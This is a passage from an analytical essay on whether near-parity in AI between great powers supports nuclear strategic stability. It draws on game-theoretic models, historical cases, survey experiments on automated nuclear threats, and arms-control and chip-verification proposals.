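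Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would carry out the more violent threats. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop activity that looks harmless, and politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. They are also unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme. But they think a state that saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

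Another obstacle, Mueller observes, is that the American AI industry is so large and has so much spare capacity that an enemy would find it difficult to cripple. Deliberately making it vulnerable to reassure China would also be difficult, because private companies own most of it.

Covert sabotage is easier to carry out but harder to turn into stable deterrence. A saboteur that wants to stay anonymous cannot easily show its rival that the threat is real, and the victim may blame the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack. Threatening to answer sabotage with equal sabotage may not deter a state that is behind, because it has less to lose from damage to both AI programmes. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who is glad to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. The leading state would then have to threaten something worse, and could risk a nuclear crisis over a damaged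 data centre.

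## Whether near-parity makes strategic stability more likely

The fifth premise is that near-parity would remove both sides' reasons to strike first. Whether it does depends on what the two sides have in equal measure, because "parity" can refer to three different conditions:

- Equal capability means that rivals have similar tools and resources, such as AI models, chips, cyber specialists and quantum computers.
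- Equal vulnerability means that an attack would do about as much damage to one side's forces as to the other's.
- Equal ability to retaliate means that each side could still inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack.

Two states with identical AI are not equally vulnerable if one keeps its missiles in submarines and the other in silos. Even if they are equally vulnerable, each may be unable to retaliate after the other strikes first, like Schelling's gunfighters, either of whom could kill the other by shooting first.

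States can also deter each other even when they are unequal in almost everything else. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, as Fearon points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have given it no noticeable power to make North Korea give up its own.

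Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side wins. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as which side has the better army. On this view, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

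Near-parity requires that no great power have a decisive lead in capability. North Korea's position implies that deterrence can work without near-parity, though near-parity might still make deterrence easier to maintain.

### The case for near-parity

Neither side has a closing window if neither expects the balance to change much. Fearon's model of preventive war can indicate how much change is tolerable. Leaving aside the losses from war, a rising state can concede enough to prevent an attack as long as its chance of winning rises in one step by no more than

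*q*(1 − *d*)/*d*,

where *q* is its present chance of winning and *d* is the discount factor. If *d* is 0.9, a rising state with a 10 per cent chance of winning can gain only 1.1 percentage points before its rival has a reason to attack. A rising state with a 50 per cent chance can gain 5.6 points, because it already holds about half of the prize and so has more to concede. Losses from war make both margins wider. Near-parity therefore leaves more room for one side to move ahead, although a sudden advance in AI could still exceed it.

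With similar AI, each side can also copy or counter what the other deploys, and Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects no technological advantage to last very long. But shorter leads do not make the weapons safer. Bracken expects the next 15 years to become more dangerous, partly because AI can help track moving submarines, missiles and leaders, and partly because more countries will have the technology.

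Fearon guesses that advanced AI would favour defenders in conventional war once more than one state had it. Better surveillance and targeting would do most harm to troops crossing open ground, as attackers must. But an attacker that is first to exploit a new technology can do better, as Azerbaijan did when drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

Rivals could also become more cautious if each has broken into the other's military networks, because neither can be sure that its own systems will work, or tell whether a failure came from an enemy or its own mistakes. Fearon calls this uncertainty "a mild force for peace", provided that it affects both sides about equally, because it makes starting any complex operation riskier.

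Suppose a disarming strike has 20 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success. The whole strike then has an 82 per cent chance of success. If hidden intrusions lower each step's chance to 95 per cent, the strike's chance falls to 36 per cent. Retaliation against cities is simpler. If it has three steps, the same intrusions lower its chance of success from 97 to 86 per cent, so they harm the attacker's plan far more than the victim's retaliation.

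However, penetration makes a government cautious only if it suspects the penetration. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the technologist Eric Drexler gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that spent years inside critical American infrastructure before it was discovered in 2023. This caution also disappears if one side gets much better at removing intruders. Fearon warns that a state able to find every enemy exploit in its own systems while disabling the enemy's command networks would greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while.

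### When each side can disarm the other

Equal offensive capabilities can be more dangerous than unequal ones. Suppose each side has a 0.9 chance of winning if it strikes first and a 0.1 chance if it strikes second. If war would cost each side a tenth of the prize, each will insist on at least 0.8 of the prize to keep the peace, and their combined demands will be 1.6 times the prize.

| Balance | Chance of winning when striking first | Each side's losses from war | Smallest share each will accept | Can a peaceful division satisfy both? |
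|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, and each can disarm the other | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.8 | No |
| One side far ahead, whoever strikes first | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 and 0 | Yes, but a lopsided one |
| Equal, but retaliation is certain | 0.9 and 0.9 | 2 | 0 and 0 | Yes, any division |

Near-parity is safer than one side having a lead if both sides are certain to be able to retaliate after an attack. If each side could instead disable the other's forces by striking first, near-parity is more dangerous than a lead, but only while nobody expects the lead to change. A leader that expects to lose its lead has a motive to attack while it is still ahead.

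Equality could be dangerous if two states each had a working exploit in the other's nuclear command network, because each would want to use its exploit before the other's attack cut off its own forces. Defenders of near-parity can argue that equally capable rivals would rarely be confident that striking first would work. With losses of 0.1 each, a bargain becomes possible again once the chance of winning by striking first falls to 0.6, and mutual penetration might reduce it that far. But this argument holds only if both governments recognise how uncertain their plans are, and players in the cyber wargames by Schneider and her colleagues tended to trust the exploits they held.

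### A challenger drawing level

Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have blamed wars on states growing at different rates. Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, holds that peace is most secure when one state is clearly the strongest. On this theory, war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes about as strong as the leading state, since both sides may then expect to win. Balance-of-power theory holds instead that rough equality keeps the peace, because no state can expect to conquer the others.

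Organski and Jacek Kugler tested power transition theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They found that major wars among the strongest states since the late nineteenth century occurred only when one state was overtaking another, but about half of these transitions did not lead to war. Graham Allison later counted 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising state threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The United States overtook Britain in one of the four peaceful cases. Other scholars dispute how Allison chose the cases.

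Balance-of-power theorists can cite the coalitions that defeated Napoleon and Hitler. These coalitions are good evidence that states combine against a dominant power, but weaker evidence that a balance brings peace, because they had to fight. The Cold War supports the second claim better. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons during the Berlin and Cuban crises, and the two superpowers avoided another confrontation as dangerous as Cuba after the Soviet Union reached rough parity around 1970. But this is only one case, and the superpowers also set up a hotline and negotiated arms treaties over the same period, which may also have reduced the danger.

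Powell offered a way to reconcile the two theories in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996). In his model, war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power, whether or not power is equal. A challenger that draws level is dangerous if it has much less territory or influence than its new strength could win. Near-parity in AI between the United States and China might lead Beijing to expect more over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

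Most of the historical wars were wrestling matches in Fearon's sense, fought before anyone had nuclear weapons. Who would win such a match matters much less if the loser can still destroy the winner's cities. It would matter more again if AI made retaliation doubtful, so neither theory can settle the question unless we know whether the second premise is true.

### Do close races make developers take more risks?

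Near-parity might reduce the temptation to attack but make AI itself more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

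Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leading team is ahead of the next by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning is then worth about *s* − *Δ* to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It prefers to lose as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses

*s* = *Δ*/*e*,

or complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.8 produces a 20 per cent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.2 produces an 80 per cent chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance with the smaller lead drops to 60 per cent.

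Knowledge of capabilities also makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, *e* at 1 and *μ* at 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, a 33 per cent risk if each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent risk if each knows both. With five fully informed teams, the risk is 67 per cent. These results assume that a team that is even slightly ahead wins everything. If a small increase in speed only improved the odds of winning, a team would gain less by cutting safety to stay just in front.

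Later models change other assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, and teams that ignore safety move faster and save money but bear the risk themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two newer results. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more competitors shifts its resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms sharing the risk of a disaster can go on racing indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to hold back, whereas Armstrong's teams were safer when capabilities were unknown. This is probably because restraint over a long race depends on seeing whether the other side is restrained too.

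People do not behave quite like the teams in Armstrong's model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more, but it increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions, neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent nor the players' general attitudes to risk made a significant difference to their choices.

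In a further, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were more than 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just done so. When both had just played safe, each step by which a player led reduced the odds by about a quarter, although this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. So the players who were behind took more risks, whereas in Armstrong's model a close rival makes the leader take more risks. Near-parity would reduce the fear of falling behind, but it would not stop rivals from copying each other's unsafe choices. An experiment with paired volunteers is also weak evidence about how governments would behave.

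AI companies provide more direct evidence. In 2025 Miles Brundage observed that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Outside testing before a release took between a few days and a few weeks, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. If close competition has the same effect on armed forces, they may put unreliable AI into warning and command systems, where a mistake could start a war despite near-parity.

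### Parity that nobody can count

Kenneth Waltz, a leading balance-of-power theorist, thought that nuclear weapons kept the peace because they allowed "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that AI undermines this kind of restraint by making decisions faster and harder to understand. Rivals could be equal in AI without knowing it, in which case parity would not reassure them.

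In Small Wars Journal, Toghrul Iskandarov makes a similar argument about "quantum power parity", by which he means that each side can deny the other a decisive advantage, neither can reliably count what the other has, and the technology leaves leaders less time to decide. He considers this less stable than nuclear parity, in which the superpowers could count warheads, limit them by treaty and rely on their ability to retaliate. A government whose systems suddenly weaken may not know whether to blame an enemy or a technical fault.

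Iskandarov adds that two countries will probably switch to post-quantum cryptography at different speeds. The slower one remains exposed for a time, even if both have equally good quantum computers. Both know this exposure is temporary, so they may compete to exploit or shorten it before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to break the older encryption.

The comparison overstates how well nuclear parity has worked. In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead, and the superpowers did not agree on their first limits on long-range nuclear forces until 1972. New START, the last treaty between the United States and Russia to set such limits, expired in February 2026. Stability also does not require a quantum form of retaliation, because nuclear weapons can still deter an attack as long as quantum tools cannot help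 to disable them.

An accurate count might not reassure both sides either. Zatsepina explains that in Russian doctrine, "strategic deterrence" means a continuous effort, in peace and war, to influence opponents by military and non-military means. Moscow could therefore regard a cyber intrusion as ordinary deterrence while Washington saw it as preparation for an attack. AI systems trained on each country's assumptions might repeat the misunderstanding faster.

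Drexler sees a benefit in some of this uncertainty, because no state can be confident of winning an AI race, which gives all of them a reason to cooperate. If it became clear which side would win, the other might respond drastically, possibly with nuclear weapons. Kreps considers ambiguity the main danger, but is concerned with a different unknown, which is whether a rival is preparing a disarming strike. That uncertainty makes leaders afraid, while doubt about whether such a strike would work makes them cautious. Drexler proposes "structured transparency", which would let rivals check specific limits on weapons without revealing sensitive details. This could make leaders less afraid of a strike while keeping them cautious about launching one.

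### Three great powers

Parity between two great powers can leave a third exposed. If the United States and China both developed AI that could find mobile launchers, each might deter the other from using it while Russia became vulnerable to both. U.S. sensors built to track Chinese launchers might also track Russian ones. Russia could respond by preparing to launch sooner or by automating more of its command system, and a false alarm in Moscow would endanger all three countries.

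Three states cannot all match their rivals combined. If A is as strong as B and C together, and B is as strong as A and C together, then C must have no strength. But each can still have a secure ability to retaliate. If each state has 400 missiles, then by Schelling's figures an attack by one rival leaves the victim with about 200, and a joint attack by both leaves about 100, which is just enough to deter.

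A third power also gives an attacker a reason to hesitate. A state that uses its missiles against one rival has fewer left to deter the other, and a cyberattack may reveal methods that the other rival can then guard against. This protection is weaker if the two strongest states cooperate, or if one of them believes it can attack without using up much of its force.

### A lasting lead or a balance

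People who prefer a lasting lead usually want the United States and its allies to have it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several examples. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) before authoritarian states do. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the race.

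People who favor seeking a lead mainly fear that an authoritarian state with a decisive lead would dominate the world permanently. Some also expect that leading in AI will help researchers learn how to make it safe. A lasting lead would also remove the leader's reason to hurry, but the period before the leader secured it would be dangerous because the rival would have a motive to act first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the race would produce such dominance. If AI improves in many small steps, a one-step lead may not be decisive, and a state may need to be at step 30 while its rival is at step 15. Rivals can prevent such a large gap by copying, stealing or sabotaging the leader's models. In 2025, AI companies were at level two or three on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, well short of what would stop a determined state. The leader might therefore take on all the dangers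 of racing without gaining a decisive lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back, so racing is better whatever the rival does. To reflect the dangers of a race, they lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, but racing is still the better choice because 1 is more than the 0 a state gets by holding back alone.

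Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion therefore depends on their argument that one side's restraint can make the other's more likely. Rendall and colleagues support them on one point, judging that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention that some dangers, such as human extinction, might be worse than a rival's dominance. Mutual racing would then have a payoff below 0, so a state should hold back even if it were sure that its rival would race.

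Much of the dispute is about whether a rival's victory would be worse than the war or accident that a race might cause. Fearon's position makes the choice less urgent, because if AI cannot end vulnerability to nuclear attack, being second is tolerable and neither panic nor a preventive war makes sense. Most governments would probably still rank their own lead first, a balance second and a rival's lead last. A balance is then the best outcome that both sides could accept, but each would have a reason to seek a lead, so keeping the balance would probably require agreements.

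### Confidence in secure retaliation

Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the effect of AI on stability depends on second-strike capabilities. A state that fears losing its weapons within minutes may accept AI that is fast but unreliable. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation for this reason. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers could likewise stem from its weak conventional forces.

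In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Automation could remove this human check. An AI model in Petrov's place would have been trained mostly on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. Horowitz expects the greatest danger early in a technology's life, when people trust it more than its performance justifies. American Patriot missile crews made this mistake in 2003, when they relied on faulty identification and fired on friendly aircraft.

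If Horowitz is right, a country somewhat behind in AI but with well-hidden submarines may be a safer rival than an equal whose missiles are all in known silos. The argument fits how North Korea deters stronger states, but Horowitz acknowledges there is too little evidence to test it. A country's confidence that it could retaliate also depends partly on the AI balance. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon expose submarines and launchers, but thinks the risk would grow if AI advanced faster than most experts expect and batteries, communications and weapons also improved. A large enough lead could then destroy the rival's confidence that it could retaliate, and restraint depends on that confidence.

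### When near-parity helps

Near-parity helps stability most when a large technological lead would make retaliation doubtful but a small one would not. Suppose a country's submarines could hide from a rival one year ahead in AI but not from one ten years ahead. Keeping the gap small would then protect the submarines, even if nobody could measure the gap exactly. Near-parity adds little if both sides are certain to be able to retaliate, and it leaves both with a reason to attack if each can disarm the other by striking first.

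Near-parity is likely to make a first strike less attractive under these conditions:

- The technologies that both sides share help them hide, repair and protect their forces at least as much as they help them attack.
- The balance changes in small steps, and neither side expects a rival that has drawn level to keep pulling ahead.
- Each side can see roughly that the balance is holding without learning how to defeat the other's forces.
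- Any third great power can retaliate against either of the other two, and against both together.
- Competition does not push either side into using unreliable AI for warning or launch decisions.

The gap of a few months between American and Chinese AI models measures capability in only one technology, so it does not establish any of these conditions. A government deciding whether to strike would also need to know whether each side can find the other's submarines.

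## Keeping deterrence stable while one side is ahead

A government that thinks its rival may soon be able to disarm it cannot count on reaching near-parity in time. Without anyone's consent, it can build more weapons, launch them on warning, delegate the authority to use them, or automate retaliation. All four steps make retaliation more likely after an attack, but the last three also raise the risk of a nuclear launch when there has been no attack.

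### Larger arsenals

China has roughly 600 warheads and is on course for about 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). A disarming strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave about 30 warheads from today's arsenal, or about 75 from an arsenal of 1,500. China can afford the increase, since Ellison and colleagues put its military spending at just under 2 per cent of national output, while the Soviet Union spent roughly 15 to 17 per cent.

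Extra warheads give little protection if they all depend on the same command network. They also look threatening, since a rival cannot be sure that weapons built for retaliation won't be used in a first strike. Ellison and colleagues observe that American leaders especially dislike being vulnerable, and tend to respond by targeting enemy nuclear forces or improving missile defence. The laggard may then need still more weapons. But a larger force of submarines or mobile launchers does not force anyone to decide faster, so it is the least dangerous of the four responses in a crisis.

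### Launch on warning

Launch on warning protects silo-based missiles because the attacker's warheads would hit empty silos. Its main danger is a false alarm, and a rival's technological lead makes false alarms more convincing.

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and produces one false alarm every ten years. If the chance of an attack in any year is one in a thousand, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If the government comes to believe that its rival's lead has raised the chance to one in ten, it will expect about half of all alarms to be real, even though the sensors are no more reliable than before.

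An attack that begins inside the command network produces no missile tracks for radars to detect. A trailing state that feared such an attack might treat the failure of its satellites or communications as sufficient warning. Ordinary faults can also cause these failures, as in 2010, when one cut off contact with 50 American missiles.

### Pre-delegation and the Soviet "dead hand"

Pre-delegation allows commanders to launch without their country's leaders, so an attacker that kills the leaders must still deal with every one of those commanders. However, any of them could launch by mistake. If 12 commanders each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of doing so, there is about an 11 per cent chance of at least one mistaken launch within ten years. A government can reduce this risk by requiring two officers to agree, or by making the authority valid only after a nuclear explosion on its territory.

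The Soviet Union built conditions of this kind into Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which may still exist in some form. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

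Leaders who trust a system like Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. But a disarming attack with cyber operations and conventional weapons would cause no nuclear explosion, so Perimeter would not respond to it. To cover that case, the lagging side would have to let the system retaliate on loss of contact alone, which a technical fault could also cause.

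Full automation would remove the official in the bunker as well. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that an AI system could act before anyone noticed a mistake, in addition to the problems of scarce real training data and misplaced trust. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. Hackers could also trigger an automated launch system or disable it. This is a particular problem for the side that is behind, because it would rely on software to protect it from a rival that is better at attacking software.

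### An experiment on automated threats

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to make its threats more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a rival that can retaliate would be irrational, so the rival may expect a human leader to back down, whereas a computer would back down only if someone had programmed it to.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three preregistered survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO operation. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order.

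In the first two experiments, members of the public each saw one randomly chosen version. The second used milder wording, leaving out a statement that a computer would make the final decision. The third had a small sample, so each Member of Parliament (MP) saw both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
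|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, automation did not make people feel significantly more threatened by Russia or more supportive of military spending. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, but were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved,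 or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

These results give only limited support to the idea that automation would help a laggard, because the experiments concern an invader trying to keep others out of a war, and a real government would seldom have firm proof that an automated system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz raise the possibility that automation could make a nuclear threat against a major cyberattack more credible. A laggard worried about its command network might find that attractive, but the MPs' answers suggest that foreign leaders might find the automated threat no more believable than an ordinary one.

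### Leaving nuclear command systems alone

A mistaken launch would endanger the leader too, so both sides have an interest in making these responses unnecessary. They could separate their nuclear networks from their conventional ones and promise not to attack the nuclear networks. Without separation, the promise would also protect many conventional forces, so neither side would be likely to keep it in a war.

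Nobody could fully verify such a promise, because code planted for spying can look like code planted for sabotage. A ban on all intrusions would remove that ambiguity, but both sides would lose intelligence that might reassure them the other was not preparing to attack. Satellites may be an easier place to start. Ellison and colleagues point out that attacks on early-warning and communications satellites risk miscalculation and create debris that threatens everyone's satellites.

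A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of how well a country protects its nuclear systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. A country can hold one without an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed country. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement remains central. AI may undermine all three assumptions. A review might also uncover an intruder's code, so the country that is behind would have a self-interested reason to hold one, and it would not have to share the results.

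### Human control over nuclear use

In November 2024 China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has not.

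After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement he described is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

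A promise of human control rules out only full automation. It still allows officers to launch on warning or under delegated authority, and it allows a system like Perimeter, which had a human official in its bunker. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and advice to decision-makers. If leaders have to act on an AI system's assessment before they can check it, it is unclear how much control they have. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. For example, governments could require a sensor independent of any AI system to confirm an attack before leaders consider a launch.

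Such safeguards would make a mistaken launch less likely. But they would not stop the leader from using AI to track submarines or break into command networks, so the laggard would still fear that its forces could be disabled.

### Arms control after New START

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without an agreed limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and his administration wanted a new arrangement that included China. By December, the United States was still not negotiating with either country, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*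 (2026).

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits on weapons, and Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders gave no date for the talks to begin. China and the United States had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then declined to continue those talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

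In one small sign of movement, Xi's statement omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Washington and Beijing may still want different things from any talks. Both endorsed "strategic stability" at their May 2026 summit, but Liu finds in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that they meant different things by it.

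Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. A freeze would slow the arms race, but if one side were ahead in AI, it would constrain the other more. China could no longer protect its deterrent by building more warheads, while the United States could go on improving its sensors, missile defences and cyber capabilities. The side that was behind would therefore probably ask for limits on some of those too. Russia and China complained in May that American plans for missile interceptors on the ground and in space threatened strategic stability, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026).

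### Three ways to avert attacks on AI projects

Other proposals are meant to prevent a war over the technology itself. The state that is behind may want to attack its rival's AI projects before they produce a decisive lead. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of discouraging such an attack into three strategies.

"Protect and preempt" means making an attack likely to fail. A state can defend, hide or harden its data centres and build spare capacity. These measures do not depend on threats or promises, but the state has to pay for them in advance, and security measures may slow its research. The attacker can also still choose the weakest point. The state could instead strike the rival's offensive capabilities first, but that risks starting the war it hoped to prevent.

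"Threaten and respond" means promising to punish an attacker. It may cost less, since the United States and China already have the forces to retaliate. The threat is fairly credible against a missile strike on a data centre, because everyone would know who had fired, but much weaker against sabotage that the attacker can hide or deny.

The third strategy, "reassure and reward", makes peace more attractive to the laggard through measures such as joint research, technology exchange or greater transparency. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. That would ease the commitment problem somewhat, because a state that broke its promise would immediately lose the rewards. But Mueller doubts that Washington could reassure Beijing this way soon, since countries are slow to change their opinions of each other.

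The strategies can also conflict. Secrecy protects a laboratory but makes its work more alarming to rivals. Sharing technology may reassure a rival while also making it more capable of attacking. Mueller therefore favours measures with few such side effects, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify who carried out an attack. He also advises a leading government not to exaggerate the military value of artificial general intelligence. Companies that need investors have an incentive to exaggerate it, and a rival may believe them.

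### Agreed parity and the arms-control "dead zone"

Governments could go beyond reassurance and agree to preserve rough parity, perhaps by limiting the largest training runs or sharing advances before a gap grew too wide. Each side would then need to know what the other was doing. In the same volume, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this is almost impossible because AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control.

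Their argument rests on two features of the technology. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors would need deep access to tell them apart. AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so that access would expose commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. By contrast, an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, which helps to explain why states have accepted such inspections.

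Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI instead of limiting AI as a whole. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to use distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products, or because they could otherwise lose access to large markets. As a precedent, Vaynman and Volpe cite long-range missiles and space rockets, which looked alike in the early 1960s. By the 1970s the superpowers had moved their missiles into remote, hardened silos and kept their space rockets above ground, which made the two much easier to tell apart. They did this for military and engineering reasons, not to help inspectors.

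The cartel is poorly suited to temporary leads. A label can show that a system is military without showing how good it is, and a state that had secretly learned to find mobile launchers would have strong reason not to label that software. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the great powers will reach major AI milestones at nearly the same time. Their proposal is therefore meant to help near-equals avoid suspicion, and it offers less to a state that has fallen far behind.

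### Guarantees built into AI chips

AI chips might offer a way out of the dead zone if they could be used to prove that their owner was keeping an agreement without revealing anything else. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small "guarantee processor" to each chip to produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done and would do. They list balance-of-power guarantees as a possible use. In principle, such chips could be made not to work in training runs larger than the agreed limit.

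Rivals would first have to trust the processor. They could design it together, or each could supply its own processor for every chip, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. International staff would oversee the factories, keep a register of chips and test finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, their chance of catching at least one compromised device would be over 99 per cent if there were 5,000, 63 per cent if there were 1,000, and only 0.1 per cent if there were just one. Testing at this rate might deter a state from building a large secret data centre, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model may require compromising only one device.

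The system would also have to account for existing chips without guarantee processors, and negotiating and building it could take longer than the lead it was meant to prevent. Equal computing power also would not ensure equal capability. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. If better methods accounted for all of that fall, a state whose methods were three months ahead could match a rival with 1.9 times its computing power.

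### Why a leader might hold back

Even if an agreement were perfectly verifiable, the leader might have little reason to accept it, because doing so would mean giving up a real advantage without solving the commitment problem. The laggard might also suspect the leader of secretly keeping its best models.

In Fearon's view, a lead in AI gives little power over a rival whose nuclear weapons still protect it. If that is right, the leader would lose little by giving up a capability it could never safely use.

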